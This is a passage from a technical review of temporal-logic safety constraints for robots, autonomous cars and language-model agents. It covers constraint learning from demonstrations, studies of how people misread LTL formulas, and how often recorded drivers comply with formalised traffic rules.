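Unsafe examples are easy to collect in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out that people shouldn't have to spill drinks or hit obstacles to teach a robot. Their method learns LTL formulas from successful demonstrations alone, assuming that the demonstrators are at least roughly efficient. Under mild assumptions, it returns the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations, if one exists. That formula may still be wrong, because it can allow behavior that the true constraint forbids.

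Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, also need no template and no unsafe demonstrations. ILCL is short for "inverse logic-constraint learning". Its formulas combine LTL operators with comparisons such as "the nearest red region is more than 0.2 away", and they apply to finite traces. The method is a game between two programs. The constraint player searches for a formula φ with the highest score

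$$F(\varphi) = \big(\text{share of earlier agents' runs that violate } \varphi\big) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all demonstrations satisfy } \varphi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy player then trains a new agent to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying this formula, and the new agent's runs are added to the collection.

In one task, the hidden rule is to always avoid red and to avoid blue until reaching green. The first agent might drive through red, and the constraint player might then propose "always avoid red". The next agent would avoid red but could still take a shortcut through blue. Those runs would satisfy the current formula, so the constraint player would have to find a better one.

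There are far too many possible formulas to try them all, so the constraint player uses a genetic algorithm. It represents each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and comparisons at the ends. The search goes as follows:

1. Build simple formulas from one or two comparisons and one temporal operator. If the state consists of ten numbers, there are 20 comparisons ("above" or "below" a threshold for each number) and 860 such formulas. The program uses some of these and adds random variations.
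2. For each formula, find the thresholds that give the best score, then subtract a penalty for large trees.
3. Keep the best formulas as parents.
4. Create new formulas by swapping branches between two parents, or by replacing, deleting or inserting a part of one.
5. Return to step 2, until a formula separates the demonstrations from all other runs or the program reaches a limit of four or five rounds.

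The policy player runs the formula's automaton alongside the environment, so the agent can observe its progress on the formula. The agent learns only at the end of a run whether it satisfied the formula. ILCL therefore spreads the penalty for a violation evenly over all steps of the run, and uses the robustness value to penalize large violations more than small ones. Training adjusts a weight λ, as in other penalty methods, so the agent is not guaranteed to satisfy even the learned formula.

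Since the game may not settle down in the available time, ILCL finally returns the formula whose agent best reproduces the demonstrators' actions.

### Four tasks and five other methods

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Hidden rule | Demonstrations | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | avoid red always, and blue until reaching green | 20 | larger area, other regions |
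| Navigation 2 | visit red, green and blue in this order | 20 | larger area, other regions |
| Wiping | press on the surface between two points and nowhere else | 100 | wavy surfaces |
| Insertion | keep a peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at the right times | 100 | steeply tilted holes |

Of the five other methods, three learn a numerical constraint on the current state and action, including the neural method of Anwar and colleagues. The other two imitate the demonstrators by dividing the task into stages and inferring rewards. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every task, in both the original and the new environments. In the new environments, the other methods broke the rule in more than 85% of runs. The one exception was an imitation method that often got stuck at the starting point in the wiping task.

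The experiment confirms that a constraint on single states can't express a rule about order, which is clear without an experiment. It is much weaker evidence that formulas are better than neural networks, because none of the numerical methods could base its constraint on the history. All methods also received the features that occur in the true rules, so none had to discover, for example, that the distance to red matters.

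In the first navigation task, one learned formula came very close to the true one. Here each colour stands for the distance to the nearest region of that colour.

- True: G(red > 0.2) and ((blue > 0.25) U (green < 0.08))
- Learned: (G(red > 0.205) and blue > 0.267) U (green < 0.081)

The learned formula has slightly different thresholds, and its "until" also covers the ban on red. This hardly matters for a run that starts away from green, since the agent must avoid red for the whole run. But if the run starts at green, the learned formula is already true at the first step and no longer forbids red.

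### The insertion rule in a tilted hole

In the insertion task, a gripper pushes a thin peg into a shallow hole. Once the peg tilts by more than about 35 degrees, it must stay in contact with the hole, and it must also keep touching one of the gripper's jaws until it is fully inserted. The demonstrations used holes tilted by at most 10 degrees. The learned formula measures the peg's position and angle relative to the hole, so in principle it still applies when the hole tilts further.

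Cho and colleagues then used the learned formulas to train new agents on simulated holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees in either direction. These agents broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs, though usually only slightly. Cho and colleagues say this is because a single bad step makes the whole run count as a violation, and because the training method only penalises violations, so an agent may break the rule to gain reward.

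Another result supports the second explanation. Among runs that fully satisfied a learned formula (one formula was checked per task), 11.2% broke the true rule in the insertion task, 1.3% and 18.5% in the two navigation tasks, and none in the wiping task. The learned formula therefore seems considerably better than the agents' attempts to follow it, although the 11.2% comes from one example and the 63.3% from all runs. A shield might close much of this gap, but it would need a model of how pegs slip.

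A real robot arm also inserted pegs into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees. Cho and colleagues reused the formula but trained a new policy for four hours on each hole. They report that the insertions succeeded and the contact was stable, but give no violation rates for the real robot.

### Cost models for language-model answers

People can often recognise a harmful chatbot answer, but nobody can define "harmful" as a comparison with a threshold. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns the constraint from human judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to predict which answers people prefer, and uses that model's output as the reward for a language model.

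In Safe RLHF, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model, whose output should be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. The language model then learns to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. After three rounds of this training, a small language model's share of harmful answers to the test prompts had fallen from about half to less than 3%.

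The cost limit applies only to an average, so many answers with negative costs can offset a few harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and apply the constraint to each prompt separately.

One could write the rule as G(not harmful), but the labelling function for "harmful" would then be the cost model. The formula would add almost nothing, because everything difficult about the rule would still have to be learned from data.

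### Learned and written constraints compared

| Question | Written constraint | Learned constraint | Tested or argued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much data does it need? | only what the detectors need | from 20 demonstrations to over 1,000 labelled runs | tested for learned constraints; nobody measured the effort of writing |
| How many violations in the original task? | few, if the formula is the true rule | from fewer to about six times as many | tested directly, in simulation |
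| Does it cover rare dangers? | if someone thinks of them | if they leave a trace in the data | mostly argued |
| What happens in unfamiliar states? | the rule still applies, but its numbers may be wrong | often too strict or too loose | tested for learned constraints, not side by side |
| What can one guarantee? | the rule, given a correct model and labels | at best the inferred rule | follows from the proofs |
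| How does one correct it? | edit the formula | edit the formula, or retrain the network | argued |

Baert and colleagues and Yifru and Baheri directly compare learned constraints with written ones, but both comparisons favour the written constraint. It is the true rule used to define violations, so unlike an engineer's formula, it can't be wrong. These experiments measure how much safety and reward an agent loses by learning the rule instead of being given it. No experiment covered here compared a learned constraint with one that a person wrote without knowing the true rule. The highway test comes closest. Its learned rules beat a hand-designed reward, but that reward was a penalty for accidents, not a temporal-logic constraint.

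Choosing demonstrations well can reduce the number needed. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) argues that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and proposes choosing the start and goal states that will make the demonstration most informative. In the small grid, one could ask for a demonstration with the goal (3,4). If the demonstrator drives there, at least part of row 4 is permitted, which no number of trips to (5,2) would show.

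Labelled violations are informative too, but someone has to produce them. For the water tank in the first example, a few runs between 1 and 1.5 litres would show whether the operator was following a rule by staying above 1.5 litres or just being cautious. Finding the true limit would also require letting the level fall below 1 litre. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) covers learning constraints without such violations, and its examples include collision avoidance for a quadcopter.

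Rare dangers are the strongest argument for writing rules down. If a danger comes up in one run out of a thousand, 100 demonstrations have only about a 9.5% chance of including it. The diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed is a small experimental example of this problem. An engineer who knows about the danger can write a rule before anyone encounters it. It is an open question how often engineers forget a rule that demonstrations would have revealed.

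A shield can enforce a learned formula as strictly as a written one, but it can't correct the formula. If 1.3% of the runs that satisfy the learned formula break the true rule, a perfect shield may still allow them. Yifru and Baheri say that their method doesn't guarantee a safe policy. By design, their loop may stop while almost one run in ten is still unsafe, or almost one in four in the task with the hazards.

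How easily a constraint can be corrected depends more on its form than on where it came from. The minimum speed in the highway formula is a separate condition, so an engineer who notices it can delete it without changing the rest. If a neural network had learned the same mistake, someone would have to collect recordings of traffic jams, retrain the network and check that nothing else had changed. This assumes that people can spot the mistake in the formula, which needs to be tested with human readers.

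A constraint can also be partly written by a person and partly learned from data. In Yifru and Baheri's templates, a person writes the structure and the numbers come from data. A designer could also use "and" to join a learned formula to a written rule about a known rare danger. The learned formula could then make the agent too cautious or create a dead end, but it couldn't permit anything the written rule forbids.

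## Studies of people reading and writing the formulas

In experiments, people often misjudged what a temporal-logic formula permits, and they made even more mistakes when they had to write one. Even researchers who had worked with these logics got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. These results weaken a common argument for writing constraints as formulas, which is that people can read them and so spot mistakes in them.

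### A claim that hardly anyone had tested

For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched a database for research from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic along with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that people can understand the formulas. Three of the 25 cited social science to support this, but none used the cited findings in its own method, and none tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

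A single search with a few keywords will miss some tests. Siu and colleagues discuss several studies of readers that the search didn't return, but all the participants in those studies had at least some training in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems), which most robot users don't have.

### Thirty games of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 62 adults. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods. Thirteen rated their familiarity with formal methods as at least 4 out of 5.

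Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a map and an STL specification. On the map, a blue player had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, which never moved. The specification limited the routes that blue could take. Participants chose between three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every route that satisfies it wins.
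- It is invalid, because no route satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because some route that satisfies it loses.

Suppose the specification requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 40. It's easy to find a winning route on the map. But the specification doesn't mention the red players, so it also permits a route straight through one of them. The third answer is therefore correct.

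On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but they also usually accepted specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they had found one winning route. An engineer who checks safety rules this way will approve some that permit accidents.

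Participants also could not tell when they were wrong. They were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better overall, but they were very confident in both their correct and incorrect answers.

To test whether the notation was to blame, Siu and colleagues presented some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Neither did the complexity of the specification, though there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on complex ones. A sample of 62 people could easily miss a small effect, but if unfamiliar symbols were the main problem, the English version should have helped noticeably.

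The setting was artificial. Participants had only just learned the game, while a plant engineer knows the plant and has more to lose from a mistake. For these reasons, Siu and colleagues don't apply their percentages to real robots. However, they consider their specifications, which had only 17 to 49 symbols, simple compared with what most mobile robots would need.

### Does it help to work through examples?

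A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also called *STL*, tested whether people do better if they have to show their work. In a similar game, blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one cell of a red player. Fifty-five people completed the experiment, each judging ten cases as "valid" or "invalid".

One group answered without drawing routes first. The other two groups had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program also rejected any route that broke the specification.

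| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them weren't significant. With fewer than 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. A large one seems unlikely, at least after a single session. (The higher scores than in the first experiment don't show that these participants understood more, because they had two answers to choose from instead of three.)

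The routes people drew help explain why the extra work achieved so little. Without feedback, 34% of them broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who failed to notice were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it than people who noticed. Drawing three winning routes does not show whether the other routes a specification permits also win.

A better strategy is to look for the worst permitted route. One participant wrote, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people whose job is to find loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, are better at this than logic experts.

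### Writing is harder than reading

These games test both whether participants understand the logic and whether they can work out its consequences on a map. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested only the understanding of the logic. They asked people to translate short LTL formulas into English and English sentences into LTL, and to judge whether a given trace satisfies a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

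The study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for each other, which showed where people tend to go wrong. In the second, 57 students answered the most revealing questions, and in the third, 29 researchers who already knew LTL did the same. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate real misunderstandings from slips.

A second team, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, ran five more surveys and reported the results in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The table combines both studies, leaving out the exploratory first round.

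| Group | People | Wrong English descriptions | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, second round | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, third round | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, fourth round | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Same course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium on temporal logic in AI | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
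| Same course, after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. This matters because writing a constraint begins with translating a rule from English.

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The course on self-programming agents and the symposium also covered LTL on finite traces, so some of the participants' mistakes concern the difference between the two versions. The embedded-systems students got harder questions after the lecture than before it, so their small improvement may understate what they learned. Each expert answered only a few questions, and in the third round each researcher wrote only two formulas.

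Judging a single trace was easier, with only 8% of these answers wrong at the symposium. Capture the flag is harder partly because people have to consider every trace that a formula permits. But the bias towards "valid" may also affect single traces. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data from the first study and found signs that people have more trouble noticing that a trace violates a formula than that it satisfies one.

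### The missing "always"

In the first study, the most common mistake in written formulas was a misplaced G, usually a missing one. This mistake occurred in 47 of the 285 formulas from the second round. Every question in every round received at least one answer with a missing G.

One of the sentences to translate was "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row." With a bomb in place of the light, this is the rule from the 9x9 grid. The correct formula and the one without G are

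G(not (bomb and X bomb and XX bomb))

not (bomb and X bomb and XX bomb)

In English, both can be read as "not on a bomb three times in a row". But without G, the second formula applies only to the three steps at the start of the trace. Consider this run:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a bomb? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The robot is on a bomb at steps 1, 2 and 3, so it violates the first formula. The second formula is already true at step 0, because the robot isn't on a bomb then, and nothing that happens later can make it false. A robot that starts on a harmless cell can therefore satisfy the second formula even if it walks onto a bomb and stays there for the rest of the run.

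The tools from the earlier sections wouldn't correct this. A shield computed from the second formula would let the robot stay on the bomb, and a monitor would report no violations. The safety proof would be correct, but for the wrong rule. An attentive designer might still notice a problem, because the shield would never block anything after the first few steps.

Other mistakes in the two catalogues can weaken a rule just as much. Here are three of them, applied to safety rules:

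| Intended rule | Formula written | Mistaken belief | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once opened, the valve stays open for three seconds | G((not open and X open) → XXX open) | XXX also covers the steps in between | open and close the valve every second |
| After an alarm, the valve stays closed for good | G(alarm → not open) | the outer G also applies to "not open" by itself | open the valve as soon as the alarm stops |
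| The motor runs until the robot arrives, then stops | motor U arrived | "until" means that the motor stops | keep the motor running after it arrives |

The first row is a particular problem because the rule is meant to limit wear on the valve. A valve that is open at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and closed in between, satisfies the formula, which only requires the valve to be open again two steps after it opens. The motor example is adapted from *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026).

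Some mistakes make a rule stricter than intended. About half of the students in the second round, and nine of the 11 in the fourth, misread U as "weak until". If they write (not enter) U permit, an agent that stays out still breaks the rule if permission never arrives. This is a nuisance, but the rule still forbids the agent from entering without permission.

Greenman and colleagues point out that their participants worked without a solver, a program that can analyse formulas. Engineers usually have one, and it would catch some of these mistakes, but not all. If an engineer designs the system and writes the formula with the same misunderstanding, the two will match and the solver will find no conflict.

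### Teaching people to avoid the mistakes

Because the same mistakes recur, a program can generate exercises that target them. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that generates such exercises. It alters a correct formula according to known misunderstandings, for example by deleting a G, and uses the altered formulas as wrong answers in a multiple-choice question. Each wrong choice therefore indicates a likely misunderstanding. If a learner repeats a mistake, the tutor explains it and asks more questions of that kind.

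By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 23% of the answers were wrong. Misplaced G was again the most common problem, at 29% of the wrong answers. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier surveys, because choosing a formula from a list is easier than writing one and the tutor picks questions that the learner is likely to find difficult. They also don't measure how much people improve with practice.

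There is therefore still little evidence on training. Experience seems to help, since the researchers in the first study made fewer mistakes than the students, but it doesn't bring the error rate close to zero. The experts in the capture-the-flag study were also no better at knowing when they were wrong.

### Letting a language model write the formula

If people are bad at translating rules into logic, a language model could do it for them. Several tools, including nl2spec (2023), already use language models to turn a rule typed in English into a formula.

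Prasad and colleagues argue for keeping a person involved. They show two candidate formulas for the sentence "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first":

red and F G(not red)

(not red) U (red and X G(not red))

The second formula is correct. The first requires the light to be on at step 0, which the sentence doesn't, and then allows it to flash any number of times before it goes off permanently. Someone who can't read LTL has no obvious way to choose between them.

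This single example doesn't establish an error rate, and newer language models may well translate such a short sentence reliably. Testing this requires a definition of a correct translation, and the choice of definition affects the result.

Comparing a formula's text with a reference answer is too strict, because equivalent formulas such as G(not unsafe) and not F unsafe don't match. Testing both formulas on a few example traces is too lenient, because the bomb rule gives the same result with or without G on every trace where the robot behaves well. The best method is to have a program check whether the two LTL formulas are equivalent, meaning that no trace satisfies one but not the other. Greenman and colleagues checked most of their participants' formulas this way, so a language model's formulas for the same sentences could be scored by the same method and compared with the students' formulas.

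Even then, a single percentage doesn't show the distinction that matters most for safety, which is whether a wrong formula forbids too much or permits too much. The first error may stop the robot from working, but the second may cause an accident. The same comparison can separate the two errors, since it shows which formula permits the extra traces.

It also assumes that the English sentence has one correct meaning. For "Blue will turn on", Greenman and colleagues expected F blue, which is also true if the light is already on. Some participants wrote that the light must first be off and later be on, and the researchers recorded such answers as reasonable variants. Even if a language model made no logical errors, the sentence alone would not determine which meaning the user intended.

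Translating the formula back into English gives the user something to check, but the translation can be wrong or awkward. Prasad and colleagues avoid language models for this step in their tutor because they worry that a model might occasionally invent a wrong translation. They use fixed patterns instead, which can produce sentences such as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". In the capture-the-flag study, people who read English text were no more accurate than those who read formulas.

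### What defenders of formulas can reply

People can use a program to analyse a formula exactly, but participants in these experiments had little or no such help. In capture the flag, for example, one could write "blue wins" as a second formula and have a program search for a route that satisfies the specification but not this formula. The grid is small enough that the search would find such a route if one exists.

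However, this requires someone to write "blue wins" correctly. Hurley and colleagues chose an aim that is easy to formalise so that every case would have a definite answer, but they meant it to stand for aims that are not easy to formalise, such as "complete the task safely". When the only complete version of the rule is in the engineer's head, a program cannot check the formula against it.

*STL Debugger* lets a user write an STL formula, look at traces that illustrate its meaning and revise it until the two agree. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that the tool was useful for writing formulas about dangerous traffic situations, even for people with a background in logic. These people were the researchers themselves, though, and they didn't measure how many mistakes the tool prevented.

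The procedure that Prasad and colleagues propose for checking a language model's output goes further, because the user doesn't need to read formulas at all:

1. The language model suggests several formulas for a rule, and the program can add variants based on common misunderstandings.
2. The program picks two of them and finds a trace that one permits and the other forbids.
3. The user says whether this trace should be allowed.
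4. The program uses the answer to eliminate candidates and repeats the process until one is left. If none is left, it reports a problem.

The program might distinguish the two versions of the bomb rule by showing a robot that starts on a harmless cell and then spends three steps on a bomb. To rule out the formula without G, the user only has to say that this isn't allowed.

Prasad and colleagues tried this with people who knew essentially no LTL, using answers from the earlier surveys as candidates. Participants classified a median of 13 traces for a rule with nine candidates, ten for one with seven and eight for one with three. That seems a reasonable amount of work for an important rule, but these numbers measure effort, not whether people ended up with the right formula. The procedure also can't find a correct formula that isn't among the candidates.

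Hurley and colleagues' participants had to think of examples themselves and tended to choose uninformative ones, while here a program chooses examples that distinguish between possible meanings. For STL, Hurley and colleagues similarly recommend showing people traces with a robustness value close to zero. Such traces only just satisfy the formula, so they are more likely to reveal a rule that permits too much.

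### No matching test for neural networks

These experiments show that people are worse at checking formulas than many researchers assumed, but none asked people to inspect a neural cost function, so they can't show whether people would do any better with one. People couldn't check a learned network by reading its weights. They could test it on examples, but they can do that with a formula too, and for an LTL formula a program can also prove that no counterexample exists. Such a proof is usually much harder for a large neural network.

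So the better argument for formulas may be that programs can analyse them, with readability as a smaller advantage. That would also affect how much a learned formula helps. The minimum speed in the highway rule is a single condition, simpler than anything in capture the flag, but an engineer who only reads a learned formula with 50 symbols might easily approve a dangerous mistake.

A direct comparison of the two kinds of constraint would give two groups of people the same task. One group would get a formula and the usual tools for analysing it, and the other would get a neural cost function and a simulator to test it in. The most important result would be how many dangerous constraints each group approves.

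## Written constraints tested on traffic records, robots and language-model agents

When researchers checked recordings of German motorway traffic against formalised traffic rules, only 37% of the vehicles obeyed every rule. Some violations were the drivers' fault, but similar tests elsewhere exposed badly written formulas and rules that nobody could follow in a traffic jam. The same kind of check can stop many unsafe plans by robots controlled by language models. In all these tests, the labels can be wrong even when the formula is right, because they come from sensors, maps or logs instead of a simulator's internal state.

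### From a traffic law to a formula

German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this and other motorway rules into formulas. They collected legal texts and court decisions, rewrote each rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it, defined the propositions, and then wrote the formula. They think traffic law is vague for good reason, because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. An autonomous car records its surroundings, so it can apply a much more exact rule.

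They use metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time windows to LTL. Their version also has operators that look back in time. O[0,3] p ("once p") means that p was true at some moment in the last three seconds. With shortened names, the distance rule is

G((same lane and in front and not O[0,3](cut-in begins)) → safe distance)

The car has to satisfy this rule for every other vehicle within sensor range. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has three seconds to restore the distance. This exception is part of the premise, to the left of the arrow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) also puts exceptions there. The formula refers only to the present and the past, so a violation can be detected as soon as it occurs, and the only memory the automaton needs is a timer for each vehicle that has recently cut in.

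The proposition "safe distance" contains most of the physics. It is true if the gap exceeds

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2|a|} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2|a_{\text{lead}}|} + v\,t_d$$

The first term is the car's own braking distance, the second is the leading vehicle's, and the third is how far the car travels before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car can brake at 10 m/s² and the leading vehicle at 10.5 m/s², with a reaction time t_d of 0.3 seconds. If both drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the required gap is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. If the car behind drives at 35 metres per second and the leading vehicle stays at 30, the required gap is about 29 metres.

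Suppose the car and the other vehicle are both driving at 30 metres per second, and the other vehicle pulls in only 8 metres ahead. If the car slows to 29 metres per second, the required gap falls to 7.9 metres and the actual gap grows by a metre every second, so three seconds is plenty of time to restore the required gap in this case.

Countries and researchers define a safe distance differently. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) used the American three-second rule, while *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formalised Chinese law, which gives distances in metres.

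| Definition | Required gap when both vehicles drive at 108 km/h |
|---|---|
| German formula, reaction time 0.3 s | 11 m |
| German formula, reaction time 1 s | 32 m |
| Three-second rule | 90 m |
| Chinese motorway rule | 100 m |

The temporal structure could be the same in all four rows. A designer who applies the formula in another country has to redefine a proposition, which changes the required gap ninefold.

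### How often drivers comply

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) did the same with recorded traffic at two German intersections. Bogdoll and colleagues analysed American city and suburban traffic recorded by Waymo.

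| Rule | Where | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance (0.3 s reaction time) | German motorways | 62.9% |
| Obey speed limits | German motorways | 77.9% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | German motorways | 94.9% |
| Don't pass faster on the right | German motorways | 99.2% |
| Don't turn around or reverse | German motorways | 100% |
| All eight rules tested | German motorways | 36.6% |
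| Stop for three seconds at a stop sign | German intersections | about 90% |
| Keep a three-second gap | American cities and suburbs | over 50% |
| Obey the speed limit | American cities and suburbs | over 60% |

On the motorways, 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule. The violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, so at most about 2% of vehicles broke more than one. Presumably this is because speeding requires an open road, while following too closely requires a vehicle in front.

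The high compliance percentages deserve less attention than the low ones. Nobody turned around in the motorway recordings, so 100% compliance shows only that the formula raised no false alarms. The stop-sign figure is also inflated, because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and still counted as compliant. If one in five did pass one, 90% compliance overall would mean that half of them broke the rule.

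*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) discusses the same problem with its own compliance score, which is 100% minus the percentage of all time steps at which a rule applies and the car breaks it. A car that breaks a rule every time it applies still scores 98% if the rule applies at only 2% of steps. The paper uses the score only to compare two planners in identical traffic, where this matters little, and not as an absolute safety rate.

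### The rule, the formula or the drivers

Drivers are probably to blame for the low compliance with the German safe-distance rule. The assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds is very lenient, since it suits a computer better than a person. With a reaction time of 1 second, the required gap would nearly triple, and compliance could only fall. However, the "always" operator makes compliance look worse than a snapshot would, because a driver who gets too close for half a second before overtaking counts as a violator, just like one who tailgates throughout the recording.

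Some of the stop-sign violations may arise because the formula is stricter than the law. German law, as Maierhofer and colleagues translate it, requires drivers to stop and give way. The formula requires them to stand still for three seconds within 1 metre of the stop line, so a careful driver who waits 1.5 metres before the line and then pulls away violates it. However, in most of the violations the study describes, drivers rolled slowly through or stopped on the line or just past it, which is at least arguably illegal too.

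Yu and colleagues report a clearer case of a bad formula. Under Chinese law, drivers should follow the best route through an intersection. The researchers translated this rule into a "virtual lane" shaped like a circular arc, with no tolerance, and many vehicles left it. They conclude that the lane needs a better range.

The motorways in Yu and colleagues' recordings have a legal minimum speed of 60 to 110 km/h, depending on the lane, and a minimum gap of 50 metres. Drivers in congested traffic could hardly meet either requirement, so the monitor recorded many violations of both. Better driving wouldn't fix this, so the rules need an exception for traffic jams. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a module that cancels such violations.

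Where the law gives no number, the researchers took one from the recordings. For example, they allow a car to drive on a lane line for 6 seconds because 99.92% of recorded lane changes took less time. This is a sensible way to find a threshold, but it makes the compliance rate almost meaningless, since they chose the limit so that nearly everyone would meet it. It also turns common behaviour into the standard, so the same method applied to following distances in Germany would produce a limit that permits tailgating. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of this work, still describes unclear thresholds as a significant challenge.

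It is less clear what an autonomous car should do among drivers who bend the rules. Maierhofer and colleagues expect that a car with fast reactions can obey the law without disturbing traffic. Bogdoll and colleagues believe that cars also need to know how people deviate from rules, and therefore measure the degree of each violation. A driver who leaves 8.5 metres where the three-second rule requires 9 metres scores 0.94. The average was 0.87 for distance and 0.97 for speed, so most deviations were small. I find no conflict in the numbers that would justify bending the distance rule, given that 11 metres is already so short. However, cars in a jam cannot strictly comply with minimum speeds.

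Planners for autonomous cars therefore often rank the rules. The 2026 rulebook paper sorts 25 rules into nine priority levels, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) is related work. In a lexicographic ranking, a plan that breaks a minor rule badly still ranks above one that breaks a major rule slightly. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how such planners relax the less important rules when they have to. The car can then cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only the least bad violation available. Someone also has to justify the ranking.

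### Learning from drivers who break the rule

These compliance rates make it hard to learn constraints from demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can only infer a ban that every demonstrator respects. If each driver has a 62.9% chance of keeping a safe distance, ten randomly chosen drivers all do so only about 1% of the time.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports tests of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into actions, here for driving. After training on expert demonstrations, the model complied with the UK Highway Code's rule on safe speed in every test on clear, wet and winding roads. On icy roads it complied only 43.6% of the time, because the demonstrations didn't always follow the rule. Further training with rewards based on the written rules raised compliance on icy roads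 to 100%.

This is a good example of a written rule correcting an error learned from the data. But the same rules were used for both training and scoring, so the result can't show whether the speed the rule permits on ice is safe. Compliance with another rule improved by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, and no scenario reached full compliance.

Ordinary driving tests may not reveal such problems. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that a planner can score almost perfectly on standard measures, such as collisions and reaching the destination, while systematically breaking traffic rules. Its main score therefore gives credit only if the car obeys the sign and arrives. Arrival is required because a car that crashes or gets stuck halfway through a turn hasn't shown that it would have obeyed the sign.

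### Checking what a language model wants to do

A language model can turn an instruction such as "bring me the parcel" into a plan for a robot, but the plan could hurt someone. Shielding can be applied to these plans too, with a separate program checking each one before the robot moves.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies the idea to cars. The language model suggests driving actions, and a reachability analysis, which computes where the car could go, filters them by testing them against formalised rules. These include the German safe-distance formula that Maierhofer and colleagues used to judge human drivers, here rewritten in LTL over finite traces.

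Safety Chip, a 2023 system for household robots, lets users state constraints in English and translates them into LTL. It checks every action a language model proposes, removes those that would break a constraint, and explains the problem so the model can look for another plan. Its developers tested it in a simulated home and on a real robot.

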